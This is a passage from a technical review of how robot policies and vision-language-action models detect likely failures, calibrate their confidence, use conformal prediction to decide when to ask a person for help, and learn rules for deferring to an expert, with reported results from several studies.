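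The simulated results do not carry over well to other kinds of task. On tasks kept out of training, the combined score reached 0.970 for moving objects and 0.741 for long tasks, but only 0.599 for tasks with varied goals and 0.581 for tasks with varied spatial arrangements. No competing detector scored above 0.63 on either of the last two sets.

Distance also misleads because an unfamiliar situation may be easy. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times under seven kinds of change. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of runs with a new object layout and 77.5% of runs with a moved camera, and every kind of change produced both successes and failures. A robot that asked for help whenever something changed would have made 751 needless requests to catch 649 failures. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore treats closeness to successful demonstrations as a raw score and uses actual outcomes to convert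 it into a probability of success.

### Detectors trained on failures

The detector in *SAFE* uses the network's internal state differently, by learning what failure looks like. When a policy was failing, its internal states tended to fall in the same region even across different tasks, so a small network can learn to recognise that region from successful and failed runs of several tasks. Each run needs only a label for its outcome, not for when things went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Its alarm threshold is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to control how often a certain kind of error occurs.

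The tests compared this detector with the other signals on four combinations of policy and simulator. For each kind of signal, the table gives the average ROC-AUC of the version that did best on new tasks.

| Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
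| Distance from recorded successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE* | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The averages are not strictly comparable, because token probabilities were available for only two of the four combinations and overlapping plans for only three. The trained detector has a modest lead on new tasks, but its ROC-AUC of 0.78 means it would rank a random success and a random failure in the wrong order about 22% of the time.

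*CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy's own confidence on task outcomes instead of using a separate detector. Because this training could also change how well the robot performs, the paper recommends evaluating confidence and performance together.

### A second model that judges progress

A separate vision-language model can assess from the scene whether the task is progressing. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier monitor, Sentinel, that combines this assessment with a check on the consistency of the robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes a system that tries a new movement after a failure and revises the whole subtask if the same failure recurs.

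Checking whether a robot is making progress could help detect failures in which it does nothing odd. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, the arm was making small, ordinary movements after 60 steps, and their detector estimated the risk of failure at 42%. The arm then hardly moved for more than 100 steps and ran out of time.

A large model used as a judge is too slow to query at every step of real-time control, and it may misread the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most confident wrong answers from vision-language models came from seeing things that were not there or getting visible details wrong. If the model mistakes a bowl on the counter for one inside the microwave, it will confidently report that the task is finished.

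### Confidence over a whole task

A robot may make hundreds of movements before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, whereas a system that names the object in a photograph is right or wrong immediately. Each movement also changes the situation the robot faces next. Some errors ruin the task, others are recoverable and many don't matter, so the robot can't calculate its chance of success by multiplying together its confidence in each movement.

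Francis-Meretzki and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task in which the right first action guarantees success and the second action has no effect. A perfect policy can choose the second action at random, in which case its confidence in that action is 50% while its chance of success is 100%.

The reliability of the confidence estimate also changes during a task. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. In two attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence started low and then rose. It fell sharply in one of them before the arm reached the bottle, and the robot knocked the bottle over; the other attempt succeeded. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting a robot with low confidence continue while it is clear of objects, and stopping it if confidence is still low when it is about to touch something. Their demonstration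 measured progress as a percentage of the finished run, which a robot would have to estimate while still working.

*Temporal-difference calibration*, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues published in April 2026, trains a predictor $f$ to estimate the chance of eventual success from the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. A simpler method would train every step on the final outcome $y$, so that all the steps in a failed run count as failures, including those that went well. Temporal-difference training uses the final outcome only at the last step $T$. At every earlier step, the target is the predictor's own estimate one step later:

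$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f(h_T)-y\bigr)^2.$$

The later estimates come from a copy of the predictor that is updated only occasionally, which keeps the targets stable. Over many runs, information about outcomes spreads back to earlier steps. For example, if 90% of runs with a firm grasp succeed, the step before a firm grasp gets a target of about 0.9, even in a run where the robot later drops the cup.

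The method comes from reinforcement learning, where temporal-difference training estimates a *value function*, the expected future reward. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value function is the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score at each step.

The method was tested on six combinations of policy and robot or simulator. Applied to the recurrent version of the detector from *SAFE*, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, it lowered the Brier score on new tasks from 0.172 to 0.097 for $\pi_0$ in simulation and from 0.288 to 0.215 for $\pi_0$-FAST on a real arm, but raised it slightly, from 0.148 to 0.163, for $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation.

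The method also worked when its only input was the token probabilities of the robot's movements. For OpenVLA in LIBERO, a predictor trained on them reached a Brier score of 0.197 on new tasks, better than the 0.364 for the plain average probability. Token probabilities contain more information about success than their poor results in the table suggest, but extracting it requires training on outcomes.

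The detectors' ability to distinguish attempts that would fail from those that would succeed, measured by ROC-AUC, improved less consistently. Temporal-difference training gave the best ROC-AUC on new tasks in four of the six combinations. For OpenVLA in LIBERO, adding it to the recurrent detector made the predicted probabilities more accurate overall, improving the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218, but lowered ROC-AUC from 0.69 to 0.65.

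### Learning when to ask from token uncertainty

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a classifier to decide at each step whether a robot running $\pi_0$-FAST should ask for help. At each step the policy produces a sequence of tokens for a short run of movements. The classifier receives four numbers for every token:

- the entropy
- the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability
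- an estimate of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the situation
- an estimate of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The last two use the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. That conversion loses information about the total amount of evidence. Two tokens with equally weak scores get the same probabilities as two with equally strong ones.

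A small *transformer*, the type of network used in language models, processes the whole sequence and outputs a help score. It can therefore use the pattern of uncertainty, whereas a simple threshold uses only the overall level.

Karli and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the training data. For *strong labels*, an expert marked every step at which the robot's movement did not contribute to the task. For *weak labels*, they recorded only whether the run succeeded. When training on weak labels, they assumed that a successful run never needed help and a failed run needed it at least once. They combined the step scores $\ell_t$ into a score for the run, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}$ with $\lambda = 6$, which is close to the highest step score.

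The robot was an arm that did tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. Karli and colleagues collected 160 runs in familiar conditions and 469 with objects moved, turned or replaced by unfamiliar ones. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set an entropy threshold that should miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. The table shows how the results compare with the expert's labels.

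| Method | Needed requests made, familiar | Requests that were needed, familiar | Needed requests made, changed | Requests that were needed, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strong labels | 78.4% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| Transformer, weak labels | 18.5% | 85.3% | 9.6% | 70.5% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 81.8% | 32.3% | 74.8% | 45.1% |

In familiar conditions, the conformal threshold met its target, missing only 18% of the steps that needed help, but two thirds of its requests were unnecessary. Entropy did not separate the steps that needed help from those that didn't well, and changing the threshold cannot correct that. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence against entropy as a score. Conformal prediction could also set the threshold for the transformer's help score.

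When the objects were changed, the strongly trained transformer missed 57% of the steps that needed help, up from 22%. The conformal threshold's *F1* (a kind of average of the two percentages for each condition) was then slightly higher than the transformer's, at 0.56 against 0.53, although the threshold classified only half the steps correctly.

Weak labels do much better when the classifier is tested on whether it flags a run that eventually fails. On that test, both transformers had an F1 of 0.75 in familiar conditions. Weak labels may be enough to detect that something is wrong with a run, but they did not train the classifier to time its requests for help. In a timing test, the strongly trained version first requested help after an average of 5.6 steps in failed runs, compared with 7.9 for the weakly trained one. The strongly trained version also made more needless requests, averaging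 0.71 per successful run compared with 0.12. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's labels are partly a matter of judgement, because people can disagree about whether a movement helps.

### New conditions and confident failure

Training a detector on some changed conditions can help prepare it for them. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training data for a detector like the one in *SAFE*. On a real arm, the detector's F1 for detecting failed runs, averaged over a range of alarm thresholds, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for $\pi_0$ and from 0.75 to 0.81 for $\pi_0$-FAST. But more than half of the $\pi_0$ runs failed, so an alarm that always predicted failure would have had an F1 of 0.73 on those runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the detector may still fail under changes unlike those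 in the added runs.

Zhu and colleagues trained several detectors on runs under changed conditions and tested them on tasks not used in training. After 60 movements, the detector from *SAFE* reached an ROC-AUC of 0.81. Their own detector combined the type of change, the robot's movements and the network's internal states. As it gathered more evidence, its ROC-AUC rose from 0.69 after ten movements to 0.85 after 60.

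Waiting also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. At movement 60, Zhu and colleagues' risk score was above the alarm threshold in 12.5% of the runs that went on to succeed, but it had crossed the threshold at least once by then in 50.7% of them. A robot that asked for help at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of these runs.

Evidence on transfer to other robots is mixed. Karli and colleagues trained a classifier with strong labels on all their real kitchen runs and tested it on simulated tasks with a separately trained copy of $\pi_0$-FAST. It classified 82% of the runs correctly, compared with 94% for a classifier trained in the simulator. But when Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved an OpenVLA predictor from simulation to a real arm, its ROC-AUC was 0.54, close to chance, and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The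 two experiments used different policies and measures, so they do not show which signals transfer best.

Failures are hardest to catch when everything looks normal to the agent. For example, a robot may fail to grasp an object and carry on as if it were holding it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure can miss a failure whose internal states resemble those of successful runs. Zhu and colleagues' full system estimates the risk of failure only if the initial image and instruction look unfamiliar. It classified them as familiar in 216 of the 1,400 runs under changed conditions, and 45 of those runs failed without receiving a risk score.

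## What does conformal prediction guarantee when a robot asks for help?

A confidence score can rank situations well without showing how low it must fall before the robot should ask for help. *Conformal prediction* sets that threshold using examples with known answers, so that the robot meets a chosen success rate. The guarantee holds only on average, and only under several conditions that often aren't met when robots are used.

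### From calibration tasks to a question

Suppose a robot chooses its next step from a short list, and a language model gives each option a probability. Its engineers proceed as follows:

1. They collect $N$ *calibration tasks* like those the robot will face, and mark the correct option in each.
2. They score each task by one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
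3. They choose an error rate $\epsilon$ and put the scores in order, smallest first. The score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ becomes the threshold $\hat q$.
4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration tasks and a 15% error target, $\hat q$ is the 85th smallest score, because 100 × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option rated 0.30 or higher. Given options rated 0.45, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.08, it keeps the first two and asks a person to choose. If the top option were rated 0.75, no other could reach 0.30, and the robot would act without asking.

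The new task also has a score, but the robot can't calculate it without knowing the correct option. If the new task comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the correct option passes the threshold. This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means the calibration tasks and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

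This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a robot with a poor model has to ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5 on kitchen tasks. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. The robot's plans still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% using PaLM-2L. The entropy threshold that Karli and colleagues tested also met its target, but most of its requests for help were needless.

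A lower target error rate requires more calibration tasks. Six are enough for a 15% error rate, but a 1% rate requires at least 99. With fewer than the minimum, the required position is past the end of the list of calibration scores, so the robot keeps every option and always asks for help.

### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues introduced conformal prediction to language-based robot planning in 2023 with a system called KnowNo. The language model first writes four different next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among them in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's rating. Rating whole sentences works less well because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. On instructions with vague quantities, the robot asked for help every time when it rated whole sentences, compared with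 79% of the time when it used multiple choice.

Those instructions were for a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls and had an 85% success target. The arm asked for help in only 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, but in 69% when the instruction was vague about position.

Ren and colleagues also tested real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot did single-step errands in an office kitchen.

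| | Sorting food | Kitchen errands |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plans with help | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed with help | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

Asking for help made the plans much better, but the sorting robot asked at 58% of its steps. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, the robots needed more help to get the same share of plans right, asking in every sorting task and 81% of the kitchen tasks. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it successfully carried out only about 86% of its chosen steps.

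Later systems try to ask people fewer questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), the language model generates an explanation before the conformal step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to leave fewer options after filtering, which lowers the help rate. *DROM* (2026) passes unclear instructions to a language model instead of a person. This saves the person's time, but the result depends on a model that can also misread the instruction.

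### Tasks with several steps

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole task. If the prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the correct option at each of ten independent steps, it contains the correct option at all ten only about 35% of the time. Real steps aren't independent or exchangeable, since each action changes what the robot sees next.

To cover tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one calibration example and score it by its worst step. The score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. If the robot applies the resulting threshold throughout a task, the correct option passes at every step in the chosen share of tasks. The calibration sequences record what happens after correct actions, so they remain representative as long as the robot keeps choosing correctly, with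 help when needed.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested a version of this on simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. They set a 90% target and used buildings that were not in the calibration data. For one navigation policy, calibrating on separate steps kept the correct action at 85.4% of steps. Calibrating on whole routes raised this to 96.5%, but the average number of actions kept grew from 2.6 to 6.7. One difficult step can set the score for a whole route, so the agent also becomes more cautious at easy steps.

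*Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) describes the same drawback for robots that push objects, where one hard-to-predict contact widens the error margins everywhere. When its predictions are too uncertain, the robot in that paper carries out fewer of its planned movements, or none, instead of asking for help.

An operator can reduce the number of questions by letting the agent act even when several options remain. The same navigation policy reached its destination in 71.2% of attempts without help. When it asked only if more than eight actions remained, it succeeded in 91.1% of attempts, with an ask rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever more than one action remained raised the success rate to 98.8% and the ask rate to 68.7%. The helper in this simulation knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so a person would probably improve the success rate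 less.

### Asking a question or requesting physical help

Yuan and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to filter a list of options, which contains the predicted outcomes of possible movements and "none of the above". Their system samples ten sequences of movements. Because the policy plans only a short way ahead, the learned simulator predicts the image that would result from each short plan, and the policy plans again from that image until the sequence covers a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing. The system then merges outcomes with the same meaning into one option.

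The robot acts if a single movement passes the threshold, asks a question if several options pass, and requests corrections by remote control if only "none of the above" passes. After a question, it rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks again. It also checks again at the next phase.

Some instructions have more than one correct option, such as "put the cup away" when either of two bins would do. KnowNo scores such a task by its most probable correct option, which ensures only that one correct option passes the threshold. Yuan and colleagues score it by the least probable one, so that all the correct options pass at the chosen rate and the robot asks instead of guessing.

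They also reduce the vision-language model's overconfidence before calibration. The model first lists what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning $\theta$ is. It then rates each option $y$ under each meaning, and the system combines the two:

$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model tends to choose that hole with high confidence. If it first assigns a 35% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.35. With the threshold from the earlier example, both options remain, so the robot asks for help.

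Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with an 85% target. They tested it on real robot arms that put a cup in a bin and a block in a hole, and on a simulated arm that fitted a square nut onto a peg. Combining possible meanings this way gave the best balance between keeping the correct options and avoiding needless questions. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its ratings, it often treated even clear instructions as ambiguous, which led to questions in nearly every case.

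The table shows results from 20 trials of each task with ambiguous instructions. In the trials it leaves out, the system asked for help or rejected every movement. The uncalibrated verifier is an earlier system that also uses a vision-language model to choose among predicted outcomes.

| System | Cup: success | Cup: wrong or failed action | Nut: success | Nut: wrong or failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
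| Policy alone | 35% | 65% | 25% | 75% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 50% | 40% | 0% | 15% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 10% | 55% | 20% |
| Calibrated, after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

On the cup task, calibration and questions reduced wrong or failed actions from eight to two. On the nut task, the uncalibrated verifier never succeeded, mainly because it rejected usable movements in 60% of trials. With clear instructions, calibration and questions changed the result by only one trial per task, raising success from 80% to 85% for the cup and lowering it from 65% to 60% for the nut.

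The last row shows the effect of learning from people's corrections. A small additional network learns the difference between the policy's movement and the person's. Afterwards, half of the ten samples can include this correction and half come from the original policy, so that the robot keeps its old skills. Success across clear and ambiguous instructions combined rose from 75% to 85% for the cup and from 57.5% to 67.5% for the nut. But wrong or failed actions on the cup task also rose, from three in 40 trials to six. Because the retrained policy produces different movements, the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

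On the cup task, people controlled the arm for about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step of human effort, which favours a system that asks questions.

### What the success rate covers

For a task $x$ with correct option $y$ and remaining set $C(x)$, the basic guarantee is

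$$\Pr\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The probability is an average over both the new task and the random choice of calibration tasks, so an unlucky calibration set gives a lower rate. With 99 calibration tasks and an 85% target, about one set in six would give a true rate below roughly 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 calibration tasks and a stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that their set would meet the target. For an 85% target, this means aiming for an average of about 89%.

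The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of situation. When someone told the kitchen robot to put the soda in the drawer, only the top drawer passed the threshold, although there was a middle one too. The person happened to mean the top drawer. A household that always uses the middle one could get the wrong drawer every time while the average over all households stayed at 85%.

The guaranteed success rate also doesn't apply separately to the tasks in which the robot acts without asking. Suppose it asks for help in 70 of 100 tasks, gets the right answer each time, and is wrong in 15 of the other 30. It has met the 85% target, but half of its unassisted choices were wrong. In the kitchen tests, 13% of plans failed and the robot acted without help in 33% of tasks, so up to 39% of its unassisted plans could have failed.

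The researchers convert this guarantee into a task success rate by assuming that the human answers correctly. If a robot asks in 67% of tasks and people choose wrongly 5% of the time, an 85% guarantee falls to about 82%. The calculation also leaves out answers that arrive too late.

Finally, KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can do what it chose. Yuan and colleagues check the robot's ability in advance, but their guarantee assumes that the simulator predicts each outcome correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. They attribute weaker results on the nut and block tasks to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. Their real-robot tests used instructions from the same lists as the calibration tasks, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles new wording.

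### When conditions change

The guarantee can fail when the robot moves to new surroundings. Feliren and colleagues first mixed their routes at random, so that calibration and test routes were exchangeable. The share of routes on which the correct action passed at every step was then, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they instead calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, the share fell below the target in five of six combinations of policy and dataset. The average over individual steps still met its target, so checking only that average would have missed the shortfall over whole routes.

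A software change can have the same effect even in unchanged surroundings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied two settings that operators often change after calibration. *Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its top options, and *quantization* stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so options rated 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13 become about 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.30, a robot that would have asked about the first two options now acts on the first without asking.

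Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification questions, aiming for prediction sets that included the correct answer 90% of the time. On the hardest dataset, the sets included it 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration, but only 63.9% on average when they did not. The drop was much smaller on a dataset of phone commands. None of the tests involved robots, but a robot that plans with a language model depends on the same settings.

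The most direct fix is to recalibrate after each change. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. This is manageable for one kitchen but would take a lot of labour for a fleet that works in thousands.

Engineers can also calibrate separately for every condition they expect and use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored the target in nearly all their tests. But more options pass the larger threshold, so a robot would ask for help more often, even where the original threshold worked. It would still have no guarantee under conditions nobody anticipated. Another method gives more weight to calibration tasks that resemble the new surroundings, but Feliren and colleagues note that it requires knowing how much more or less common each situation has become.

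A robot can also adjust its threshold while it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this for an arm that learns from an expert's corrections. The arm keeps an error margin around each movement it predicts, and asks for help when the margins grow too large. Whenever the expert shows the correct movement, the system updates the margin $q$:

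$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma(\text{err}_t - \epsilon).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With a 10% error target, each miss widens the margin nine times as much as each hit narrows it, so the adjustments cancel out when one movement in ten is a miss. Since the expert gives only occasional feedback, the full method makes larger adjustments when feedback is rarer.

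This version does not need exchangeability, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. A robot could make many errors just after a change, make fewer later, and still meet the guarantee, even if an early error broke something. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. They also set the margin size at which the robot asks for help by hand, so the guarantee does not determine how often it asks.

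In simulation, the researchers changed where the expert wanted a cup placed. With the adaptive method, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20%, the rate of unprompted corrections, to about 60%. A method based on disagreement among several networks rose only to about 30% and learned the new goal more slowly. Even with the extra help, the expert's movements fell outside the adaptive margins about 40% of the time just after the change and about 20% later. When the researchers changed the arm's starting position instead of the expert's goal, the adaptive method performed about as well as the older ones.

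## How is a rule for deferring to an expert learned from data?

A conformal threshold depends only on the robot's own scores, and its success rate holds only if whoever answers is right. *Learning to defer* allows for an expert who makes mistakes. Engineers use records of an expert's past decisions to find where the expert does better than the machine, then train the machine to leave those cases to the expert. Most of this research concerns classification, such as reading X-rays or filtering abusive posts, so the expert usually supplies a label rather than taking control.

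### The predictor, the rejector and their loss

The standard formulation comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A *predictor* $f$ gives an answer for any input $x$, and a *rejector* $r$ decides who answers: the machine if $r(x)=0$, the expert if $r(x)=1$. Each training record holds an input $x$, the correct answer $y$ and the expert's decision $m$. The loss is the average rate of mistakes by whoever answered:

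$$L(f,r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A further term can charge for the expert's time.

Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right about $x$. The best rule defers whenever $e(x)$ is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer. This is the earlier comparison of failure rates, with no penalty for asking. But nobody knows these probabilities. The expert may also see things that the machine can't, in which case the records are the only evidence of when this helps.

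Training a neural network means changing its weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss above provides no such direction because a small change in the weights usually leaves every decision, and so the number of mistakes, unchanged. Occasionally a decision flips and the number jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate*, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss.

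Plausible surrogates can fail this test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and whether to acquire extra information for that expert. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert without the information. One natural surrogate multiplies a smooth loss for choosing the expert by a smooth loss for choosing the information. With exponential losses, it scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two costs. That gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the wrong expert, however much data it has, because the score includes the 0.90 cost of an option it would never use.

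### The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. If there are $K$ answers, the network produces $K+1$ scores, the last of them for deferring, which they write as $\perp$. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\perp$ that add up to one. The surrogate for one record is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

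The term $-\log p_y$ is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the correct answer's share grows. The other term applies only to records where the expert was right, and it shrinks as the share for deferring grows. If the expert was wrong, only the ordinary loss remains, so training raises the correct answer's share, which lowers the share for deferring because the shares add up to one. If the expert was right, one term favors a larger share for the correct answer and the other a larger share for deferring. The balance depends on how often the expert is right in similar cases.

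At the minimum, the shares are

$$p_k=\frac{\Pr(y=k\mid x)}{1+e(x)},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{e(x)}{1+e(x)}.$$

The shares all have the same denominator, so the largest share belongs to the option most likely to be right. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The answers' shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06, and the share for deferring is 0.44, so the machine defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the share for deferring falls to 0.33 and the most likely answer's share rises to 0.40, so the machine answers.

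A simpler method trains the predictor on its own, trains another model to predict when the expert will be right, and defers to the expert when the second model's confidence is higher. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it arrives at the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail otherwise. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of cases, and the predictor can only separate answers with a straight line. A predictor trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. Training it together with the rejector can leave the larger group to the expert, so that the predictor fits the smaller group well.

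Engineers can strengthen this specialisation by giving the predictor's term less weight on records that the expert got right, but the surrogate is then no longer consistent, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. A robot that starts with a finished policy and learns only when to hand over cannot specialise.

### Estimating how often the expert is right

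Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate finds the right decision in theory, but Verma and Nalisnick showed that it can estimate the expert's reliability poorly. Rearranging the formula for $p_\perp$ gives the estimated chance that the expert is right, $e = p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$. A share of 0.44 gives about 0.8, as it should. But the softmax also allows shares above one half, and a share of 0.6 gives 1.5, which isn't a probability. Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds and guessed on the rest. For 39.4% of the test images, $e$ was above 1.

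The machine may still defer in the right cases, because the decision depends only on which share is largest. But the rules for handing over control need the actual failure rate, because they combine it with the penalty for asking and the chance that the human is ready.

Their remedy is *one-vs-all* training, in which every score answers its own yes-or-no question and the scores no longer compete for shares. Let $g_k$ be the score for answer $k$ and $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is small when $z$ is large and positive. The loss for one record is

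$$\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp) & \text{if } m=y\\ \phi(-g_\perp) & \text{if } m\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Minimising the one-vs-all loss raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the others. It also raises the score for deferring, $g_\perp$, when the expert was right and lowers it when the expert was wrong. The expert's reliability is estimated as $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. This loss is also consistent. In the CIFAR-10 test, the estimate had an expected calibration error of 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version after impossible values were capped at 1. Accuracy was about the same or better on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-vs-all classifiers might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare. This may affect robots, which often have few recorded failures.

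### Later losses

Both losses are now starting points. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, list successors that deal with underfitting, scarce expert data and several experts, along with further work on calibration. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, adds deferral to the best few experts at once and defences against inputs designed to mislead the system. When options differ in cost, a common surrogate is

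$$\sum_j (C-c_j)\,(-\log p_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of choosing expert $j$ on this record and $C$ is an upper limit on all costs. Cheaper options get more weight.

Consistency only describes what happens with unlimited data, so a consistent loss can still waste a small dataset. Montreuil and colleagues analyse training in which only some records show how an expert would have done with extra information. If half the records show it, the usual correction counts each of those twice and ignores the others. The estimate of the expert's performance then varies with the number of such records, even if the expert performs identically every time. Their alternative uses a *reference* expert whose result appears on every record. Suppose an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong in 20% of cases, the option's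 overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Every record helps estimate the reference's error rate, including those that lack the extra information.

### Deferring over a sequence of steps

These losses treat each case separately, but an agent's action now affects the situation it meets next. Joshi and colleagues, whose treatment program compares deferring now with deferring one step later, defer when

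$$\Pr\bigl(V_{\text{policy now}} < V_{\text{expert now}} - c\bigr) > \tau.$$

Each $V$ is the expected total reward from this step onwards, $c$ is the cost of the expert's time and $\tau$ is a safety threshold. Both values assume that the system will keep using its deferral rule afterwards, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step, settling later deferrals before it evaluates earlier ones. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. To estimate it, the algorithm uses the data to sample many possible models of that response and counts how often deferring is better.

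An artificial test shows why looking ahead matters. A patient moves through eight states, one with a penalty of 5 and the rest with a reward of 1. In three earlier states, the machine's policy makes mistakes that raise the chance of reaching the bad one. When deferring carried no penalty, the full method deferred in those earlier states, while a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred once the patient was already in the bad state.

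The other tests used a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The table shows the average total reward, with the share of steps deferred in brackets.

| Method | Artificial | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
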